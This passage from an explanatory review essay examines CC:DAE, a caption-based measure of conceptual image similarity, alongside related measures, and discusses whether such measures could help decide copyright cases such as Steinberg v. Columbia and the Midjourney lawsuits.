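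Some evidence suggests that the figures don't depend on one particular set-up. Achille and colleagues redrew the plot of the two cars using the image generator Stable Diffusion to compute the reconstruction loss, and report similar results. Captioning models have also improved. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used captions from five newer models, and a manual check found them mostly correct, with minor errors such as a wrong number of objects. But those captions were at most two sentences long, while LLaVA's problems were with long captions.

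### Changing the prompt

One of the paper's figures compares three images: a photograph of Notre-Dame, a pointillist painting of Notre-Dame (made of small dots of colour), and a pointillist painting of a boat on the Seine. With the prompt "Describe the content of the image", the photograph and the painting of Notre-Dame are closer to each other than the two paintings are. With "Describe the style of the image", the two paintings are closer.

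The distance between two images changes with the prompt, so a critic could say that it isn't a property of the images. Achille and colleagues reply that some choice of this kind is unavoidable, as their theorem on structure was meant to show, and that the prompt is therefore a useful control. The reply is reasonable, because people also judge similarity differently when asked about style instead of subject, but it means that a distance is meaningful only together with its prompt.

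The example overstates what the prompt can do alone. For this figure, the authors also penalised candidate sentences that CLIP scored as close to the opposite prompt, so sentences about content lost points when the prompt was about style. The example also covers only one set of three images, and no benchmark in the paper tests whether a style prompt brings the distances closer to people's judgements of style.

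### Later measures

Liu and Soatto (2024), in *Conjuring Semantic Similarity*, reversed the idea by comparing texts by the images they evoke. Their method gives Stable Diffusion the same random noise twice, once with each text as the prompt. At every step from noise to picture, it measures how much the model's predictions differ between the two prompts. It scored an average of 65.4 on the seven sentence sets, about the same as the trajectories method with LLaMA-13B and slightly below CC:DAE.

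This method offers a picture as its explanation. For "Snow Leopard" and "Bengal Tiger", a user can watch spots turn into stripes. The method works less well for words that are hard to draw. On a standard set of verb pairs, its correlation with human scores was −14.3, compared with 10.3 for the text encoder inside the same image generator. Liu and Soatto also point out that an image may never capture the meaning of a phrase like "imaginary numbers".

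A more serious challenge to CC:DAE comes from similarities that a caption of one image tends to leave out. A row of matches at different stages of burning resembles a row of bananas at different stages of ripening, but a normal caption of the first mentions matches and fire. In *Relational Visual Similarity*, Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this kind of likeness. They found the shared logic hard to put into words from a single image and much easier from a group. So they collected 532 groups of images by hand, each with a common pattern, and had a model write one caption per group with the objects left blank, such as "transformation of {subject} over time". They trained a captioning model on these groups, used it to caption about 115,000 images, and trained a similarity model called relsim on most of those captioned images.

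In one test, relsim searched a collection of about 28,000 images for the closest match to each of 1,000 query images. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rated from 0 to 10 how well each match shared the query's logic. Relsim averaged 6.77 and CLIP 5.91. Two methods that asked an untrained captioning model for an abstract caption of each image separately did worse than CLIP, at 5.33 and 4.86. The model kept naming objects in its captions despite being instructed not to. People also preferred relsim's matches to those of the other methods.

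CC:DAE describes each image separately too, so it can recognise the matches and the bananas as similar only if one of its sampled captions states the pattern. A better prompt may not be enough, judging by the two low scores, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test CC:DAE, which uses many captions per image and checks each against both images. Relsim also looks at one image at a time after training, so the problem seems to be what ordinary captioning models have learned to mention. CC:DAE could use a captioning model trained on groups of images. Relsim's training is also contrastive, which is further evidence that contrastive training can capture concepts if the captions express them.

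Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues doubt that a measure needs to generate text at all. In *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?*, a paper for the 2026 ESANN conference on neural networks, they call generating text "computationally heavier and indirect". They were criticising a different method and don't cite CC:DAE, but the point about computation applies to it too. To compare every pair among 1,000 images, CC:DAE would score each image's 20 captions against all the other images, which is about 20 million scorings. A method that turns each image into a list of numbers runs its network 1,000 times, and comparing the lists then takes almost no computation.

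Their own measure, CSIM, breaks an image network's output into separate features that a person can label, such as "stripes" or "long sleeves", and compares two images by how strongly each feature is present. Users can change how much each feature counts. For pairs of striped and plain garments, the average similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.72 when the authors ignored the features for pattern, and fell to 0.40 when they counted only those. This does the same job as the prompt in CC:DAE more directly, but someone has to inspect the features first. The authors did this by hand and kept 59 out of 100. They tested CSIM only on fashion photographs and have not yet compared it with human judgements, so it can't be ranked against CC:DAE on accuracy.

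No one appears to have published a rerun of CC:DAE with a model from 2025 or 2026. Better models would probably raise its scores, since the closely related trajectories method improved from 49.3 with the small GPT-2 to 66.6 with LLaMA-33B on the sentence sets. It is not known whether better models would also make long captions reliable enough to use the same calculation for the readable figures and the benchmarks.

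## Can it help decide whether one image copies another?

Achille and colleagues illustrate the legal problem with two pictures from a 1987 New York case, *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures*. The first is Saul Steinberg's cover for *The New Yorker* of 29 March 1976, listed as *View of the World from 9th Avenue* in Fisher's *Steinberg Illustrations* (2014). It shows the view west over a few carefully drawn blocks of Manhattan. Beyond the Hudson River, the rest of the United States is a small, nearly empty patch, and China, Japan and Russia are flat shapes on the horizon. The second is Columbia's poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson*. It shows the view east over Manhattan, past London, Paris and Rome, to a cluster of Russian buildings, with the film's three main characters in front.

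Judge Stanton (1987) ruled for Steinberg on copying without a trial in *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc*. He accepted that anyone may draw a map of the world from a self-centred point of view. Other people had made such posters for other places, and he saw no evidence that those infringed. But Columbia's artist had also taken Steinberg's way of drawing the map. Both pictures show a view straight down a wide two-way street that crosses two avenues before it reaches a river, although most cross streets in New York are one-way. Both have a sketchy style, spiky lettering, a blue strip for the sky and a red band for the horizon. The poster also repeats oddities in Steinberg's shadows. Steinberg had invented his buildings, so the similarities could not be explained by both artists drawing the same street. Columbia's art director had also hung Steinberg's poster in his office and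 told the artist he hired to use it.

Achille and colleagues say that specific visual elements common to both pictures are hard to identify, and that the court relied on the arrangement of similar features. This is only partly true of the opinion, because Stanton discusses arrangement but also lists specific elements, including water towers, a red sign above a parking lot and the façade of one building. Achille and colleagues also admit that a text-only method like theirs can't efficiently describe similarities in visual arrangement. They report no distance for the pair, and none of their benchmarks contains a copyright dispute.

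Achille and colleagues argue for using the measure in law because there seem to be as many notions of similarity as there are judges or juries. A large model, by contrast, draws on text from millions of people, and researchers can measure and calibrate its biases. Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, quote several legal scholars who make the same complaint about the law, one of whom calls the similarity requirement "copyright infringement's black box". Stanton quoted an earlier judge, Learned Hand, who thought such decisions must "inevitably be ad hoc".

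A fixed model with fixed settings would give the same pair of images much the same score in every court. But calibrating the score requires a set of right answers, and ratings of everyday photographs don't establish which pictures infringe. The two sides would also argue over the settings, since changing the prompt can change which images are closest.

### What copyright leaves free

United States law, in 17 U.S.C. 102(b), denies copyright protection to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". The main objection to using CC:DAE in court is that it measures conceptual similarity, and concepts are on that list. Copyright protects the particular way someone expresses an idea. Two painters who have never met might both paint a lighthouse in a storm with one lit window, and a fairly long description would fit both paintings. CC:DAE would rate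 them as very similar, even though they might share only an idea.

Courts have several tests for whether a defendant took expression as well. Under the ordinary-observer test, which Scheffler and colleagues trace to *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), the court first asks whether the defendant copied at all, and then whether an ordinary person would think the copying went too far. Stanton asked whether an average lay observer would recognise the second work as taken from the first.

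*Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a software case, set out a three-step test. The court first breaks the original work into levels of abstraction, from its details up to its overall purpose. At each level, it filters out whatever copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas, public-domain material and anything needed for efficiency or compatibility. Finally, it compares what remains with the other work. Courts have since used similar filtering in cases about advertisements, architecture and dolls.

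The first of these steps goes back to Hand's opinion in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930). The author of a play had sued the makers of a film with a similar plot. The play was about a Jewish family and an Irish family whose children marry. Hand observed that leaving out more and more of a play's incidents produces a series of increasingly general patterns that all fit the play. Somewhere in the series, the pattern becomes too general for copyright to protect. Hand thought nobody could ever fix that boundary, but he ruled for the film company.

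### Could longer descriptions locate the line?

The descriptions in CC:DAE look like Hand's series in reverse, because they start general and add detail. This suggests a reply to the objection, though Achille and colleagues don't make it. Two pictures that share only an idea should become distinguishable soon after the descriptions go beyond that idea, while a copy should keep matching its original through much more detail. The budget at which the curve rises above zero might help show whether the likeness extends to expression, and a court could see from the captions what the pictures share.

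The *Steinberg* case can test this reply. Columbia's poster took Steinberg's expression as well as the idea that the posters of other places took. As the descriptions get longer, the measure should keep Columbia's poster close to Steinberg's cover for longer than, say, a similar poster of Boston. It might, because the cover and Columbia's poster both show New York. But the two could separate almost at once, because the short description "a film poster with three people" fits only Columbia's picture. Stanton gave the characters and the credits little weight, because copying part of a work can infringe however much the copyist adds. The one-way distances might help, since a description of the cover may fit the poster better than a description of the poster fits the cover.

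Coding length is also a doubtful measure of how abstract a description is. "A map that mocks New Yorkers' sense of their own importance" states an idea anyone may use, but the sentence is unusual and probably takes many bits. "A red sign above a parking lot" probably takes fewer, yet it describes one of the details that counted against Columbia. Each pattern in Hand's series leaves out something from the one before. Descriptions sorted by coding length, shortest first, needn't be related in this way, so a protected detail can appear before the idea it belongs to.

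Even if the order were right, the method doesn't mark the point where idea ends and expression begins. Researchers could look for that point by running CC:DAE on images from decided cases and checking whether infringing pairs take longer descriptions to tell apart than the others. No one appears to have published such a test, and the best cut-off for cartoons might be wrong for photographs.

The method also has no step that filters out common material. Columbia argued that its poster shared only standard features with Steinberg's, and Stanton agreed that any drawing of New York streets could be expected to include water towers and lampposts. Steinberg's complaint was about how the poster's artist had drawn them. A caption that mentions water towers raises the similarity of two pictures whether or not the towers are drawn alike, and ordinary captions rarely describe the drawing in enough detail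 to show which is true.

Some of what a court needs to know isn't in the pictures. An artist who independently produces the same image as someone else doesn't infringe. Stanton also held that less similarity is enough when the defendant admits to having had access to the original, so under his rule the cut-off would depend on evidence about the artist. The federal appeals court for California and other western states dropped that rule in 2020. Proof of copying doesn't settle a case either. In *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Co*, Kaplan (2005) considered a beer advertisement that had almost certainly imitated a photograph of a basketball star, but the main question was still how much of what the advertisers had copied was protected.

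The reply therefore supports only a modest use of CC:DAE. It could help a court list what two images have in common at different levels of detail, which is roughly the first step of the *Altai* test. The court would still have to do the filtering and decide how much similarity is too much.

### How much does the original help?

Scheffler and colleagues also use description length, but they ask how much easier it is to produce the second work with the first one at hand. Their measure, which they call derivation similarity, is

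$$\mathrm{DerSim}(x,y\mid bg)=LK(y\mid bg)-LK(y\mid bg,x)$$

Here $x$ is the original, $y$ is the accused work, and $bg$ is the background, meaning everything the two sides agree is unprotected. $LK$ is the smallest total of length plus the logarithm of running time among programs that produce $y$ from the material after the bar. Including running time discourages programs that try every possibility. The score is zero if the original doesn't help produce $y$. If $y$ is an exact copy, the score is about equal to the value of $LK$ for producing $y$ without the original.

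Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so the authors turn the measure into a contest. The plaintiff writes the shortest program she can that produces $y$ from $x$ and the background. The defendant does the same without the protected parts of $x$. The court then decides whether the difference in length between the two programs is too large.

One of Scheffler and colleagues' examples is *Herbert Rosenthal Jewelry v. Kalpakian* (1971), in which a company that sold a jewelled bee pin sued the makers of similar pins. They put the size and shape of the bees in the background and describe each pin as a list of jewels. Access to the original then shortens the description of the defendants' pin only where the jewels are the same on both pins. To use invented numbers, if that description took 200 bits without the original and the shared jewels accounted for 10 of them, it would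 take 190 bits with the original, and the score would be 10.

Achille and colleagues conclude that the real score was close to zero, which agrees with the court's finding of no infringement. But they assume a small overlap because the court found one, so the example illustrates the formula more than it tests it. Defendants won all six cases the authors work through in detail, so the paper never shows a high score in a case that a plaintiff won.

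The formula does deal with the objection about ideas. In *Steinberg*, the background would include the idea of a self-centred map and the usual contents of a New York street, but not Steinberg's layout and façades. Access to his layout and façades would therefore shorten a program that draws Columbia's poster. The formula also takes visual arrangement into account, because the program has to reproduce the picture itself. The court and the parties still have to decide what belongs in the background.

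Subtraction also avoids the problem that made the Normalized Compression Distance fail. In the earlier example of two noisy copies, having the first copy shortens the description of the second by the 10,000 bits that describe the clean picture, whatever the resolution.

In practice, though, a saving of that size would be easy to miss. For an image of ten million bits, the noise alone takes about 800,000 bits, so a program little more than 1% longer than necessary would hide it. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that their measure works badly when both programs are long. They suggest that the plaintiff narrow the claim to the part of the work that matters.

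### Models as judges

Other researchers have used AI models to apply the legal test directly. *CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to follow the three steps of *Altai*. The model first describes the elements of both images, such as composition, theme and colour, then removes those it classifies as unprotected. Three copies of the model score the similarity of what remains and debate their reasons for up to five rounds. Another copy then gives a final score and an explanation.

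The authors tested CopyJudge on D-Rep, a collection of image pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and counted any pair rated 4 or higher as infringing. They also generated images of ten cartoon characters and ten artworks and selected infringing and non-infringing examples by hand. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. PDF-Emb is a copy detector trained on 36,000 D-Rep pairs, and SSCD is a network that recognises images after they have been edited.

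| Method | D-Rep | Cartoon characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyJudge | 75.67 | 91.67 | 93.33 |
| PDF-Emb | 79.90 | 61.67 | 81.67 |
| SSCD | 43.65 | 58.33 | 90.00 |

CopyJudge's clearest success is on cartoon characters. Its lead over SSCD on artworks comes from two images in a test of only 60. Its D-Rep score is less impressive than it looks, because few of the pairs counted as infringing: about 27%, judging by the results of the weakest methods, which called nearly every pair infringing. A method that always answered "no" would be right about 73% of the time, though it would never catch a copy.

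These tests also can't show whether the filtering is legally correct, because none of the labels comes from a court. The D-Rep ratings measure similarity, so a filter that correctly ignored shared ideas might lower the score. On a sample of 200 pairs, adding the three steps to a single model raised its accuracy from 73.7% to 76.5%, and the full system reached 78.5%.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, address copying in only part of an image, such as a logo in a corner, which comparing whole images can miss. Their system uses the image generator's attention maps, which show how strongly each area of the picture responds to each word of the prompt. It selects the areas with the strongest response and uses CLIP to compare them with patches of the protected image. It also rewrites risky prompts. For example, it changes a plumber in a red cap and blue overalls, which might produce Nintendo's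 Mario, to a technician in neutral colours.

AMCR was right on 73.5% of D-Rep pairs and SSCD on 43.1%, but AMCR's score too is only slightly better than always answering "no". On images from LAION-5B, a huge collection from the web, AMCR scored 59.3% and SSCD 57.3%. Yin and colleagues don't say who decided which of those images infringed, and they didn't compare AMCR with CopyJudge.

In *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that comparing single images is the wrong approach for a generator that can produce endless pictures, so they compare two sets of works. They use a network to turn each work into a list of numbers, then test whether works in the same set are more alike than works from different sets. Finally, they shuffle the works between the sets many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

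Five to ten images per set were often enough to detect a difference. The test reliably separated AI-generated art from human art, which people in an earlier study had told apart only about 58% of the time. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that image generators mostly do more than reproduce their training data. But a generator could produce an exact copy of a film frame once in every thousand images and still pass as distinct, and they accept that rare memorisation remains possible. Their test can help show how a generator generally behaves, but it can't show whether one particular image copies another.

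### Lawsuits over generated images

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and the court later combined their case with one from Warner Bros. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the complaint lists prompts that produce images similar to Disney's works and treats those images as unlawful copies and derivative works.

The rulings so far have mostly been about evidence. In June 2026, the court decided that the studios need not hand over prompts they had tried but left out of the complaint. According to Tushnet's *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), the court noted that the case involves tens of millions of subscribers' prompts and that the two sides were completing a plan for statistical sampling. PayAuthors reports in *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) that on 29 September a magistrate judge approved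 a procedure for Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a full copy of the data it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model.

Midjourney has also asked the court to reject the claim that it is liable for its users' infringement. According to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026), it argues that an online service isn't liable merely because some people misuse it. The request was still pending in mid-October. In a separate case, a federal judge in California refused in May to dismiss the studios' claims against the makers of Hailuo AI, a Chinese generator. Bloomberg's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that the judge found it plausible, but did not decide, that near-perfect likenesses of the studios' characters infringe.

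Neither of the two Midjourney orders relies on a computed similarity score or decides whether any image infringes. It isn't clear that any court has relied on such a score.

These cases may suit CC:DAE better than *Steinberg* does. Courts protect distinctive characters as well as particular pictures of them, and a character in a new pose may share few pixels with any frame of a film. A captioning model can still name the character in both images. An automatic score could also help people choose which images to examine first. This would be useful because, according to Bloomberg's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, plaintiffs will probably have to argue each alleged infringement separately, since the outputs vary.

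The measure would still need a way to filter out similarities that come from uncopyrighted material. The caption "Snow White" fits both Disney's film character and a new drawing based on the Grimms' tale, which anyone may illustrate.
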